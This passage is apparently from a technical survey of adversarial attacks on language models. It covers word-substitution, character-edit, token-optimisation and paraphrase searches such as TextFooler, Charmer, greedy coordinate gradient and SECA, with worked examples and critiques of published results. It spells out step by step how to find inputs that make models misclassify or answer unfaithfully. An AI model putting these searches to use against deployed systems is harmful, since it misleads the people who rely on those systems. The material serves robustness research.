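A simple way to measure a word's importance is to delete it and run the model again:

importance of word i = P(y | x) − P(y | x without word i)

A typical search then goes through these steps:

1. Rank the words by importance.
2. List possible replacements for the highest-ranked word.
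3. Discard any replacement that breaks a constraint.
4. Test the others and keep the one that lowers the probability of the right answer most.
5. Stop if the model's answer has changed. Otherwise, go on to the next word.

Suppose a classifier gives the review "The film is slow but deeply moving" a 0.92 probability of being positive. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Word removed | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
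|---|---|---|
| The | 0.92 | 0 |
| film | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| is | 0.92 | 0 |
| slow | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| but | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| deeply | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| moving | 0.35 | 0.57 |

The search starts with "moving". It then skips "but", because replacing common function words tends to ruin the grammar, and goes on to "deeply". It allows only replacements that keep the sentence similarity at 0.85 or higher.

| Word | Replacement | Sentence similarity | Probability of "positive" |
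|---|---|---|---|
| moving | touching | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| moving | stirring | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| moving | affecting | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| moving | relocating | 0.70 | not tested |
| deeply | profoundly | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| deeply | intensely | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| deeply | terribly | 0.90 | 0.31 |

"Relocating" fails the similarity check, so the search discards it without a query. Of the other three, "affecting" lowers the positive score the most, but the model still classifies the review as positive, so the search keeps "affecting" and moves to the next word. With "affecting" in place, both "intensely" and "terribly" turn the prediction negative, and the search stops. It has used 14 queries: one for the original, seven for the deletions and six for the replacements. If each of the seven words had three replacements, testing every combination would take 4⁷ − 1 = 16,383 queries.

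The ranking can miss useful changes because deleting a word measures how much it supports the right answer, not how much harm a replacement could do. Removing "slow" makes the review more positive, so the word ranks last, although replacing it with "tedious" might have turned the prediction negative at once.

The loop also depends on small differences in probability. If a service returned only the label, deleting "deeply" would appear to change nothing. If the model draws its answers at random, a searcher could estimate the probabilities by asking repeatedly. But for a probability near 0.9, a standard error of 0.01 requires about 900 replies, so ranking the words of this one sentence would take about 7,200.

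### Replacing words: TextFooler and BERT-Attack

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which follows this loop closely. It ranks words by deletion, but if deleting a word changes the predicted label, it also adds the rise in the new label's probability to that word's score. In the example, the importance of "moving" would be 0.57 + (0.65 − 0.08) = 1.14.

For each word, TextFooler takes up to 50 of the nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors described earlier. Jin and colleagues set the minimum cosine similarity at 0.7, but Morris and colleagues report 0.5 for the same attack. A replacement must also have the same part of speech as the original word, and the new sentence must pass a similarity check. If several replacements change the predicted label, TextFooler chooses the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original, so it would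 choose "intensely affecting" over "terribly affecting". If none does, it keeps the replacement that most lowers the probability of the correct label.

The paper is inconsistent about the similarity check. In the explanation, the check compares each candidate with the original text, but in the pseudocode it compares the candidate with the current, partly altered text. The second version would let small shifts in meaning add up.

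The ranking makes a large difference when the number of changed words is fixed. TextFooler reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0 to 11.5 per cent. When Jin and colleagues chose the same share of words at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3 per cent. On entailment, accuracy fell to 4.0 per cent with the ranked search and to 59.2 per cent with random choice.

TextFooler looks up synonyms without considering the rest of the sentence. In one failure, it changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other". *BAE* (2020) and *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) address this by taking replacements from a masked language model, which predicts words using the rest of the sentence as context.

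BERT-Attack replaces each word in turn with a mask symbol, instead of deleting it, and measures how far the correct label's score falls. It then runs BERT once on the whole unmasked sentence and takes the K most likely tokens at each position as candidate replacements. Leaving the words visible favours tokens closer in meaning to the original. If the method masked "cat" in "I like the cat", "dog" would be just as fluent a guess. Using the unmasked sentence also avoids running BERT again for every word.

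The method filters out function words and, for sentiment tasks, antonyms, because a masked language model doesn't separate "good" from "bad". If BERT splits a word into t pieces, K candidates for each piece give K^t possible combinations, which the method ranks by perplexity, keeping the best K. The other limits are loose. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) lists a K of 48, a minimum sentence similarity of 0.2 and a maximum of 40 per cent of words changed.

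Li and colleagues compared the two attacks on BERT classifiers:

| Texts | Average words | TextFooler, accuracy left | TextFooler, queries | BERT-Attack, accuracy left | BERT-Attack, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 43 | 12.5% | 357 | 10.6% | 213 |
| Yelp reviews | 157 | 6.6% | 743 | 5.1% | 273 |
| IMDB film reviews | 215 | 13.6% | 1,134 | 11.4% | 454 |
| Fake news | 885 | 19.3% | 4,403 | 15.5% | 1,558 |

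On the three sets of longer texts, BERT-Attack needed about two queries per word, one of which was used to rank the words by importance. On an entailment test, trying the most important words first cut accuracy to 7.9 per cent, compared with 20.2 per cent for a random order and 27.2 per cent for trying the least important first.

Some of these successful attacks probably changed the correct answer instead of fooling the model. When Li and colleagues asked people to label entailment pairs, the majority answer was right for 90 per cent of the original pairs but only 70 per cent of the altered ones. For film reviews, the figures were 91 and 85 per cent.

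### Editing characters: DeepWordBug and Charmer

DeepWordBug, from Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, misspells important words. It offers four ways to score a word's importance:

- the change in the output when a marker for "unknown word" replaces the word
- the change when the word is added to the words before it, with the rest of the text left out
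- the change when the word is added to the words after it
- a weighted sum of the second and third scores

DeepWordBug then goes down the ranking and makes one random edit to each word. Substituting, deleting or inserting a letter counts as 1 towards the limit ε, and swapping two neighbouring letters counts as 2. The method stops once the total reaches ε. It queries the model only to rank the words, because it doesn't compare several misspellings and its pseudocode doesn't check whether the label has changed.

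This works on the word-based networks of 2018 because they have a fixed dictionary. Almost any misspelling of an important word is missing from the dictionary, so the network receives the same "unknown" embedding whichever letter is wrong. Current tokenizers would split the misspelled word into pieces instead, so the effect depends more on which letter is wrong.

Gao and colleagues also ranked words by the size of the gradient and made the same edits. With ε = 30, this cut one network's accuracy on Amazon reviews from 95.5 to 86.9 per cent, while ranking by the "unknown word" score cut it to 40.7 per cent. Across two networks and eight datasets, the "unknown word" score lowered accuracy more than the gradient did in 15 of 16 tests. This is probably because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to a word's embedding, whereas a misspelling changes the whole embedding.

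A budget of 30 edits is large, though. At one edit per word, it is enough to misspell more than a third of an average Amazon review, which has about 83 words. Oddly, randomly chosen edits reduced accuracy only to 93.9 per cent.

Charmer searches more carefully and needs far fewer edits. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) treat every single-character edit as a replacement. They put an invisible marker between characters and at both ends of the text, so a text of n characters has 2n + 1 positions. Replacing a marker with a character inserts that character, and replacing a character with a marker deletes it.

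The software tests each position by inserting a space there, or deleting the space if there already is one, and recording the margin loss. It then takes the 20 positions with the highest loss, tries every character in the alphabet at each, and keeps the single edit that raises the loss most. If the label hasn't changed, it ranks the positions again, because the edit may have changed which ones matter. The Levenshtein budget, 10 for most datasets, limits the number of rounds.

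In a set of short film reviews, the texts average about 214 positions and the alphabet has 55 characters. Each round therefore takes about 214 queries to rank the positions and 1,120 to test 56 edits at each of the top 20, while testing every edit at every position would take about 12,000. A faster version tests edits only at the top-ranked position and needs about 270 queries per round.

These are results for a BERT classifier on the same reviews:

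| Method | Uses gradients | Success rate | Average character edits | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | no | 100% | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Charmer, one position | no | 100% | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| DeepWordBug | no | 81.4% | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| TextFooler | no | 95.2% | 17.2 | 0.9 |
| GBDA | yes | 83.4% | 12.2 | 9.3 |
| TextGrad | yes | 94.0% | 21.6 | 19.9 |

BERT-Attack succeeded on 69.6 per cent of the reviews in an average of 240 seconds. The standard deviation was 1,763 seconds, so a few texts must have taken much longer, probably because they contained words split into many pieces. With K = 48 candidates per piece, a word in four pieces has over 5 million combinations.

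The table doesn't isolate the effect of gradients, because the methods also differ in the changes they can make. GBDA and TextGrad replace whole tokens, which takes more character edits than adding a bracket. The table does show that a search without gradients can fool this classifier with one or two edits. The faster version of Charmer also succeeded on 95.5 per cent of the reviews against Llama 2-Chat 7B, a chat model from 2023, with 2.6 edits on average.

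Charmer doesn't check whether its edits preserve meaning. Most of them insert punctuation, which seldom changes whether a film review is positive, but its edits would be more likely to change the correct answer to an arithmetic question.

### Beam, genetic and random search

The loop in the worked example ranks the words once, at the start, and keeps that order. Greedy search instead tests every allowed replacement of every word at each step. Suppose a text has 20 words with 10 replacements each, and the search may change each word once. The loop takes at most 220 queries, 20 to rank the words and 200 to test replacements. Greedy search tests 200 candidates in the first step, 190 in the second and so on, up to 2,100 in total.

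Beam search, described earlier for HotFlip, extends the b best texts instead of only the best one. With b = 8, the same text needs up to 15,400 queries. The extra queries give some protection against a bad first choice. If "affecting" does more harm than "stirring" as a single change, but "stirring" does more harm when combined with another change, greedy search drops "stirring" and beam search may keep it.

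Genetic search works on a population of altered texts, typically 60. In each generation, the software chooses pairs of parents, favouring those with a higher loss, and combines their changes into a child. If one parent has a replacement for "moving" and the other has one for "deeply", the child may inherit both. The software then picks a random word in the child and gives it the most harmful replacement. With 10 replacements per word and 20 generations, this takes about 60 × 20 × 10 = 12,000 queries, whatever the length of the text. Combining two acceptable texts may break a constraint, so the software has to check each child.

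Particle swarm optimisation also keeps a population of texts. It alters each text by copying changes from that text's best version so far and from the best text in the population. It tests replacements for every word of every text, so it can need up to about 240,000 queries for the 20-word text.

Random search is the simplest method. It changes one or more tokens at random and keeps the change if the loss improves. One version tests 128 random candidates per step, changing a block of neighbouring tokens at first and shorter blocks later. Whether this works depends on how common useful changes are. If one change in 100 improves the loss, there is a 72 per cent chance that 128 random candidates include at least one improvement. If only one in 10,000 does, the chance is about 1 per cent.

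### Comparing searches under the same rules

*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) held the replacements and constraints fixed and changed only the search, so that success rates would be comparable. These are some of its results for BERT, with synonyms from the dictionary WordNet. The Yelp reviews are much longer than the film reviews.

| Search | Yelp, success | Yelp, queries | Film reviews, success | Film reviews, queries |
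|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by deletion | 54.3% | 238 | 54.0% | 40 |
| Ranking by size of gradient | 53.7% | 94 | 53.4% | 24 |
| Random order | 53.9% | 118 | 53.4% | 24 |
| Greedy | 63.2% | 1,480 | 59.4% | 69 |
| Beam, b = 8 | 67.3% | 9,674 | 65.8% | 303 |
| Genetic | 62.1% | 8,257 | 65.6% | 1,063 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 65.4% | 2,078 |

Yoo and colleagues recommend ranking for long texts or tight budgets, and beam search for texts of a sentence or two. Particle swarm optimisation needed on average 6.3 times as many queries as beam search, leaving out one extreme case, for a success rate only 1.2 per cent higher. Genetic search did worse, using more queries than beam search in 11 of 15 settings and having a higher success rate in only one.

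Random order does surprisingly well in this table, although it did badly in the test by Jin and colleagues. Jin and colleagues fixed the share of words to change, while Yoo and colleagues let the search go on through the text, so a search in random order could make up for poor early choices by changing more words. On Yelp reviews with synonyms from word vectors, random order changed 8.2 per cent of the words, ranking by deletion 6.9 per cent and beam search 3.2 per cent. A good ranking is therefore most valuable when the search may change only a few words, but it can also matter without such a limit. With a larger set of replacements on Yelp, random order succeeded in 72.3 per cent of cases and ranking by deletion in 91.9 per cent.

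The gradient helped little in ranking words. Ranking them by deleting each word or replacing it with an "unknown word" marker did at least as well as ranking by gradient size in 12 of the 15 settings. In one entailment test, attacks that used the gradient's order succeeded in 68.4 per cent of cases, compared with 82.6 per cent for a random order. The gradient does save queries, because one backward pass scores all the words.

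The choice of allowed replacement words affected the success rate more than the choice of search method. On Yelp, the same greedy search succeeded in 39.5 per cent of cases with synonyms from word vectors and in 93.2 per cent with replacements from HowNet, a dictionary that describes words by small units of meaning. With the word-vector synonyms, the success rates of the best and worst searches differed by only 17 percentage points.

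Greedy search usually came close to beam search, which suggests that changes seldom achieve much more in combination than they do one by one. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the problem may be approximately submodular for transformers. If so, greedy search would do well for the reason Lei and colleagues proved for simpler networks, but the experiment doesn't prove approximate submodularity.

### What the gradient adds

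In June 2026, Ben-Tov and Sharif published a larger comparison as part of *TROPT*. They ran 14 search methods on four open language models with between 8 and 26 billion parameters. Each search started with 20 random tokens placed after an instruction and changed them to make a specified reply as likely as possible. Every run could use up to 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, so methods that needed fewer operations per step could take more steps. For each model, they used 15 instructions and three random starts, and ranked the methods by the lowest loss they reached.

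| Method | Source of the candidates | Candidates tested per step | Average rank out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | gradient | 128 | about 3 |
| MAC | gradient with momentum | 256 | about 3.5 |
| Greedy coordinate gradient | gradient | 512 | about 4.5 |
| RAL | random numbers | 32 | about 5 |
| HotFlip | gradient | none | last |

The difference between two methods is statistically significant if their average ranks differ by at least 1.48. PAL, a variant of greedy coordinate gradient that samples its candidates somewhat differently, beat the original by slightly more than that. MAC, another variant, adds a share of earlier gradients to the current one, which makes the shortlist more stable from step to step. The continuous relaxations GBDA and PEZ trailed, as did the beam searches, some of which stopped after using less than a tenth of the allowed computation.

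RAL replaces the gradient in PAL with random numbers, so it has no information about which tokens might help. It still performed as well as greedy coordinate gradient, within the margin of error. HotFlip, which relies only on the gradient's estimate, did significantly worse than every other method. Much of the success of these searches therefore comes from testing real candidates and keeping the best, and much less from how they choose which candidates to test.

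RAL is close to the control missing from the experiment by Ciosek and colleagues, and its rank suggests that a search can do fairly well without gradients.

The gradient still seems to help. PAL, which uses it, ranks about two places above RAL, which doesn't, and that gap is larger than the margin of error. But the gradient isn't the only difference between them. PAL tests four times as many candidates per step, while RAL can take about four times as many steps for the same computation. The ranks also don't show how large the difference in loss is.

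A searcher who has the gradient has little reason not to use it. By a common rule of thumb, a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so computing a gradient takes about as much as three. Testing PAL's candidates takes 128 forward passes, so the gradient would account for roughly 2 per cent of the compute in each step. The main drawback of relying on gradients is that they require the model's weights.

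With a tenth of the computation, the ranking of the methods had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking at the full budget. With a thirtieth, the correlation was only 0.58, partly because beam searches make quick progress and then stall. PAL came first at every budget.

Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the test on four embedding models. The search added 30 tokens to a passage to bring its embedding closer to the average embedding of a set of queries. PAL had an average rank of 2.31, MAC 2.48 and greedy coordinate gradient 3.14. The ranking correlated at 0.94 with the one for language models. The margin of error was larger, at 2.03, so the differences between these three methods are not statistically significant.

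Small changes to a method can move it several places in a ranking, but combining changes doesn't always combine their gains. When Ben-Tov and Sharif combined PAL's sampling with MAC's momentum, the result ranked slightly above both, but the difference was within the margin of error. *Claudini* (Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents designed optimisers that reached lower loss on random targets than tuned versions of earlier optimisers.

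All the methods in this comparison could fill their 20 or 30 positions with almost any tokens, and the result didn't have to make sense or stay close to an original prompt. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method is best under a tight limit. The gradient might matter less if each word has only ten allowed replacements, because a search can test them all without a shortlist. But it might matter more if very few of the allowed changes do any harm, since random candidates will usually miss them and even a rough guide would save many queries.

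The evidence on whether gradients help constrained searches is mixed. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that a gradient-based search over character edits did worse than Charmer's greedy search. For word replacements, the gradient-based search by Hou and colleagues worked well. These experiments used different constraints and mostly tested classifiers much smaller than current language models.

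## How are whole sentences rewritten to make a model fail?

The searches described so far change a prompt one piece at a time, so they can't reach most paraphrases. One paraphrase of the question about p is "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" The original has 10 words and the paraphrase has 12, so word swaps alone can't turn one into the other. With insertions and deletions, the change still takes at least six word edits (seven if the comma after "24" counts), and the texts along the way aren't sentences. If the first edit replaces "What" with "If", the result is "If is the value of p in 24 = 2p?", which fails any reasonable check of fluency or meaning. A search that checks every step would stop there, while one that checks only the final text would have to search through strings that are almost all nonsense.

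Synonym swaps can turn a sentence into about 26 billion texts if ten of its words have ten synonyms each, but nearly all of these texts keep the original grammar. Rewriting the whole sentence therefore needs a generator, a model that reads the original and writes a complete new sentence. The search then only has to compare finished sentences.

### Early generators

Three papers from 2018 rewrote sentences in different ways. Mohit Iyyer and colleagues trained a network to paraphrase a sentence to fit a given grammatical outline. Someone looking for failures can try several outlines and keep a paraphrase that changes the classifier's answer, but an outline that doesn't suit the sentence tends to produce a bad paraphrase. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues looked for general rewrite rules, such as replacing "What" with "Which" before a noun. One rule can expose the same weakness on thousands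 of questions, but it produces only the rewordings it describes. Zhengli Zhao and colleagues trained one network to turn lists of numbers into sentences and another to do the reverse. Their search starts from the numbers for the original sentence and tries nearby lists, which tend to give similar sentences, though nothing ensures that the meaning stays the same.

Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2021), in *A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers*, adjust the generator itself. For each text, their method changes the weights of a masked language model until the texts it produces fool a classifier. It minimises

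β × (1 − D(x, x0))² − log(1 − C(x))

C(x) is the probability that the classifier gives the correct label, and D(x, x0) is an estimate of the number of word edits. The first term is zero when exactly one word has changed and 4β when three have. The second falls from 2.30 to 0.22 as C(x) falls from 0.9 to 0.2.

An exact edit distance has no useful gradient, because it counts whole edits. Fursov and colleagues therefore trained a network to estimate it, using about two million pairs of texts. Each round of the search then takes four steps:

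1. The language model gives probabilities for the token at every position.
2. The Gumbel-softmax, described earlier, samples a text from them.
3. The two networks compute C and D for that text.
4. The gradient of the loss updates the last layers of the language model.

Among the sampled texts that fool the classifier, the method keeps the one with the fewest word changes. The loss uses a substitute classifier trained on half the data. The search never queries the real target, a larger classifier called RoBERTa.

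On short film reviews, the attack reduced RoBERTa's accuracy from 94 to 53 per cent. Texts sampled from the language model without any adversarial loss reduced it to 72 per cent, so random rewriting accounts for more than half of the fall. The method also can't paraphrase freely, because the language model outputs one token for every token it reads and so can't make the text longer or shorter.

Some of the rewrites reversed the opinion in the review. "Flat, misguided comedy" became "witty and misguide good comedy", for which "positive" is a fair label. The edit-distance term does little to prevent this, since changing "flat" to "witty" counts as one edit. When Fursov and colleagues asked crowd workers to label altered reviews, the majority label matched the original label for about 70 per cent of them. The figure was 72 per cent for reviews altered by HotFlip, which hardly affected the classifier,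 so some of the disagreement may come from the workers or from ambiguous reviews. The paper gives no figure for unaltered reviews.

### Asking the model to perturb its own input

Attackers no longer need to train a generator, because a model that follows instructions can write the adversarial text. Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Can Fool Itself*, had the model under test write it. They call their method PromptAttack, which is also the name of the token-swapping method from 2022.

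The request has three parts: the original text with its correct label, an instruction to write a new version that keeps the meaning but that the model would label differently, and guidance on how to change the text. The text can be changed in nine ways, three each for characters, words and sentences. The sentence-level instructions are to paraphrase, to change the syntax, or to add a short meaningless username at the end.

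A filter then compares the new text with the original. Character and word edits may change at most 15 per cent of the words, and every text needs a BERTScore of about 0.92 to 0.94, depending on the task. If a text fails, the method falls back on the original, which counts as a failed attack. These are success rates on a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, averaged over six classification tests:

| Instruction | Without examples | With five examples |
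|---|---|---|
| Replace up to two words with synonyms | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Change up to two letters | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| Add a meaningless username | 13.7% | 15.2% |
| Paraphrase | 9.6% | 15.0% |
| Change the syntax | 11.8% | 17.0% |

Most of the improvement in paraphrasing came from film reviews, where five worked examples raised the success rate from 10.4 to 39.2 per cent. On the other tests, the rate stayed between about 6 and 12 per cent. The filter is weak for paraphrases because they have no limit on changed words, and a paraphrase can reverse the meaning and still get a high BERTScore. Some of the successes on film reviews may therefore be cases where the paraphrase changed the correct label.

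PromptAttack's full method tries all nine instructions and succeeds if any of them works. Without examples, it succeeded 42.5 per cent of the time. If the instructions succeeded independently, the combined rate would be about 60 per cent, so they seem to work on many of the same texts. The method tries each instruction once and does not use the results to guide later attempts, even when a failed rewrite almost changed the label.

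### SECA, line by line

SECA, published by Liang and colleagues in October 2025, uses each attempt to guide the next. It needs a target model whose output probabilities are visible, a proposer that writes new versions, and a checker that judges equivalence. As before, y* is the wrong option that the search is meant to make likely.

1. Make the original prompt x0 the best prompt so far, and fill the candidate list with N copies of it.
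2. Ask the proposer for M rewrites of each candidate.
3. Run the target on each rewrite, and keep those with a higher log P(y* | x) than the best prompt so far.
4. Send these to the checker, and discard any that are not equivalent to x0.
5. Add the survivors to the candidate list, then cut the list to the N prompts with the highest log P(y* | x).
6. Make the top candidate the new best prompt, and return to step 2.

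The search stops when log P(y* | x) passes a set threshold or the rounds run out. Liang and colleagues set N and M to 3 and allowed 30 rounds, so the target receives at most 9 rewrites per round and 270 in total. The best prompt never gets worse, because old candidates stay on the list until better ones replace them.

The software assembles each request at random from lists of verbs ("rephrase", "recast"), styles ("nuanced", "expressive") and sentence templates, because a proposer that gets the same request every time may return the same sentence. The software also gives the proposer the answer options and the correct answer, with an instruction to leave the answer unchanged. The search has no separate test of fluency and relies on the proposer to write normal English.

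Here is one round for the question about p, with N = M = 2 to keep it short. The options are 4, 8, 12 and 24, and the target answer y* is "B" (8). The probabilities are invented. The last rewrite extends Liang and colleagues' example of a rewrite that changes the meaning.

| Prompt | P(B) | log P(B) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the value of p in 24 = 2p? (original) | 0.02 | −3.91 | best prompt so far |
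| Which value of p satisfies 24 = 2p? | 0.01 | −4.61 | discarded in step 3 |
| Twenty-four is twice the number p. What is p? | 0.06 | −2.81 | passes the checker |
| If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p? | 0.15 | −1.90 | passes the checker |
| Twenty-four is what you get when you square p and double it. What is p? | 0.30 | −1.20 | rejected by the checker |

The highest-scoring rewrite changes the question to one whose answer is about 3.46, and it would be kept if the checker didn't reject it. The two equivalent rewrites replace the copies of the original on the candidate list, and the "doubling" version becomes the best prompt. In the next round, the proposer rewrites both, and a new version must score above −1.90 to be kept, so improving the "twice" version from −2.81 to −2.20 would not be enough. This rule reduces calls to the checker, but it also discards rewrites that might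 have led to better ones after another round.

Liang and colleagues quote an answer to the "doubling" version in which the target model chose 8 and gave the working as p = 24/2 = 12/2 = 6/1 = 8.

### How often SECA succeeded

Liang and colleagues took multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU collection and kept the 347, across 16 subjects, on which every target model ranked the correct option first. An attempt succeeds if the target picks a wrong option and GPT-4.1 judges its explanation to be false or unfaithful to the question. The table shows the share of questions with at least one success in 30 attempts, on subsets of 218 questions. The last column is for greedy coordinate gradient, the token search described earlier, which adds a string to the end of the question.

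| Target | Unchanged question | SECA | Appended string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 48.20% | 80.29% | 6.26% |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.52% | 81.24% | 9.86% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.19% | 36.86% | 0.57% |

SECA raised the rate by 32, 18 and 27 percentage points. Thirty attempts can hide part of the effect, though, as the results for mathematics questions show:

| Target | Unchanged, 1 attempt | SECA, 1 attempt | Unchanged, 30 attempts | SECA, 30 attempts |
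|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8% | 30% | 73% | 70% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0% | 23% | 4% | 52% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0% | 27% | 6% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 7% | 52% | 39% | 61% |

SECA had no effect on Llama-3-8B when measured over 30 attempts, but it made failure in a single attempt almost four times as likely. Even when the failure rate is low, at least one failure is much more likely in 30 attempts than in one, so the single-attempt rates are closer to what a user would experience. Each subject has only about 22 questions, so one question changes a subject's result by about 5 percentage points.

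The effect was smaller in some subjects that depend on recalling facts. On international law, SECA succeeded within 30 attempts on 7 per cent of questions for GPT-4o-Mini and 5 per cent for Qwen-2.5-14B. Liang and colleagues suggest that questions requiring reasoning are easier to disrupt.

The prompt may have made that disruption easier because it ends with "The correct answer is option:", so the model has to name a letter before working through the problem. A model that reasons first might avoid some of these errors. Liang and colleagues did not test such models, because SECA requires the answer token to be at a known position and the length of the reasoning is unpredictable.

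The experiment also lacks a control that gives the target an equivalent rewrite chosen at random and counts the target's failures. It compares the best of up to 270 rewrites with the original wording, so it doesn't show how much harm an ordinary rewrite would do. The average log P(y* | x) did rise over successive rounds, which is evidence that the search contributes something.

The same gap affects the finding that SECA's prompts were longer than the originals and used more varied vocabulary. Liang and colleagues suggest that this may obscure the point of the question. But the proposer was asked for "creative", "sophisticated" and "linguistically rich" wording, so its unsuccessful rewrites were probably long and varied too. Comparing successful with unsuccessful rewrites would show whether wordiness matters.

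### Is the comparison with an appended string fair?

As an attack, the appended-string method did much worse than leaving the question unchanged. Liang and colleagues explain that the search begins by adding a meaningless string, which lowers the probability of the wrong answer so much that the search never raises it back to its original level. Using the original prompt whenever the search failed would have done at least as well as leaving every question unchanged.

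Liang and colleagues also reduced the settings and the number of questions because the method was slow on their hardware. They tested 32 candidates per step for 300 steps, whereas Ben-Tov and Sharif tested 512 per step with the same method when they compared search methods. The result therefore doesn't show that appended strings can't produce wrong answers.

The two methods also had different constraints, since SECA had to preserve the prompt's meaning and the other search could add anything. The prompts with appended strings were far less fluent than SECA's, and the checker rejected 96 to 98 per cent of them. The comparison supports the claim that an unconstrained token search rarely produces an acceptable rewording. Comparing the searches themselves would require giving both the same constraints, a sensible starting point and similar amounts of computation.

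### Rewriting questions about a fixed text

In August 2026, Sharma and colleagues came closer to such a comparison by running several searches under the same final test of equivalence. They studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds passages relevant to a question and gives both to a model. The searches could change only the question. The passages stayed the same even if the new wording would have retrieved different ones, so any new error came from the model that wrote the answer.

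The questions came from three datasets. FailSafeQA has questions about long financial documents, and ANAH-v2 has questions about people, places and events. FaithEval uses deliberately false passages, and the model has to answer from the passage rather than from prior knowledge. In one passage, chickens in Wyoming became healthier after farmers drove away the hawks. The model is asked what would probably happen next, and it should predict less disease.

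Sharma and colleagues tested five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and five closed ones, and they give the number of examples as 100 per dataset. They adapted six methods, most of which had been built for other purposes:

| Method | How it changes the question | Success on open models | Success on closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy coordinate gradient | swaps tokens within the question | 0–27% | not tested |
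| AutoDAN, simplified | swaps in synonyms | 0–11% | not tested |
| PAIR | a language model rewrites it, using a judge's comments | 4–48% | 12–50% |
| SECA with output probabilities | proposes and filters rewrites | 15–61% | not tested |
| SECA with a judge's score | proposes and filters rewrites | not tested | 10–70% |
| SRA | adds up to three tokens at the end | 6–82% | not tested |

Both token-swapping methods could use only replacements to which BERT assigned a high probability in context and that kept the cosine similarity high. Under those limits they achieved little, and the questions they produced were often unnatural. SECA with output probabilities did better than greedy coordinate gradient in all 15 combinations of open model and dataset. Whole-sentence rewriting therefore seems to find failures that constrained swaps miss.

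SRA had the highest success rates, but it doesn't rewrite sentences. In one case it added the letter "A" after a question about the suspected cause of an earthquake. Llama-3.2-1B treated the letter as the start of a multiple-choice list, generated the remaining options and chose one. Sharma and colleagues count a prompt with such an addition as equivalent to the original because the addition carries no information. A person might read the "A" as a typo, but it misled the model about the question's format.

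For the closed models, Sharma and colleagues replaced log P(y* | x) with a score from a language-model judge. The judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, applies five yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the passage supports every claim in the answer. These are the results for SECA in this black-box form:

| Model | Success, FailSafeQA | Success, ANAH-v2 | Success, FaithEval | Faithful answers on FaithEval, before and after |
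|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 16% | 14% | 47% | 0.86 → 0.48 |
| GPT-5-nano | 25% | 22% | 52% | 0.84 → 0.42 |
| GPT-5-mini | 25% | 24% | 70% | 0.72 → 0.22 |
| GPT-5-chat | 16% | 10% | 57% | 0.92 → 0.38 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 51% | 40% | 57% | 0.82 → 0.36 |

The success rate was highest on FaithEval for every model. GPT-5-mini's fall from 0.72 to 0.22 means that rewording often stopped it from following the passage, which is a serious fault in a system that answers from a company's own documents. An answer that departs from one of FaithEval's false passages may be true of the real world, so the fall doesn't mean that the model became wrong about ordinary facts. Results on FailSafeQA and ANAH-v2 better indicate how often rewording causes errors when the passage is true.

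Larger models were not consistently safer. Among the three Llama models, the share of faithful answers to unchanged finance questions rose with size from 66 to 94 per cent. But on FaithEval, SECA succeeded against 35 per cent of the smallest model's correct answers and about 60 per cent of those from the two larger models.

### What counts as a failure

In many of the successful attacks, the model declined to answer, hedged or said it lacked information. Sharma and colleagues found such abstention in 56 per cent of the successful attacks from SECA with output probabilities and 23 per cent of those from the black-box form, where faulty reasoning was more common, at 29 per cent.

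The method encouraged models to abstain. When it had access to output probabilities, it searched for questions that made the string "Unable to answer" as likely as possible. Four models in the published examples also gave the same reply, "Unable to answer based on given passages", which suggests that their instructions included that sentence as an option. If abstentions were spread evenly over the models and datasets, a success rate of 61 per cent would fall to about 26 per cent once they were excluded.

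Declining to answer is a failure if the passage contains the answer, but it differs from making something up, which is what "hallucination" usually means. The judge's instructions allow a model to answer that the passage lacks information, so it is unclear why the judge marked so many abstentions as unfaithful.

Some of the other failures are genuine. Gemma3-1B answered correctly when asked for the "original purpose" of a German warehouse, which was a granary. When asked for the "initial intent behind the creation" of the building, it answered that the aim was to transform the technology of concrete silos. The passage mentions that change as a result of the construction, so the second answer confuses a result with the purpose.

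Other cases are doubtful. GPT-5-nano listed five subsidiaries of a bank holding company when asked for all those mentioned in a filing. It listed three when the question was rewritten to ask what "its subsidiary companies" were. According to the passage, the company owns those three directly and its bank owns the other two, so the shorter list is a reasonable answer to the rewritten question.

The judge's errors add further uncertainty. Two annotators who reviewed a sample agreed with 75 and 87 per cent of its verdicts that an answer was unfaithful. In the black-box attacks, the same judge also guided the search, so the search tends to select rewrites whose answers the judge wrongly marks as unfaithful. The equivalence judge also accepts some rewrites that people reject, as an earlier section described, so some of the successful rewrites probably changed the question.

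The samples are also small. The captions give 100 examples, but every accuracy for the closed models is a multiple of 2 per cent, as it would be with 50 examples. With 50 examples, a measured rate of 25 per cent has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Chance could easily explain the difference between 16 and 25 per cent on FailSafeQA, but not GPT-5-mini's fall of 50 points.

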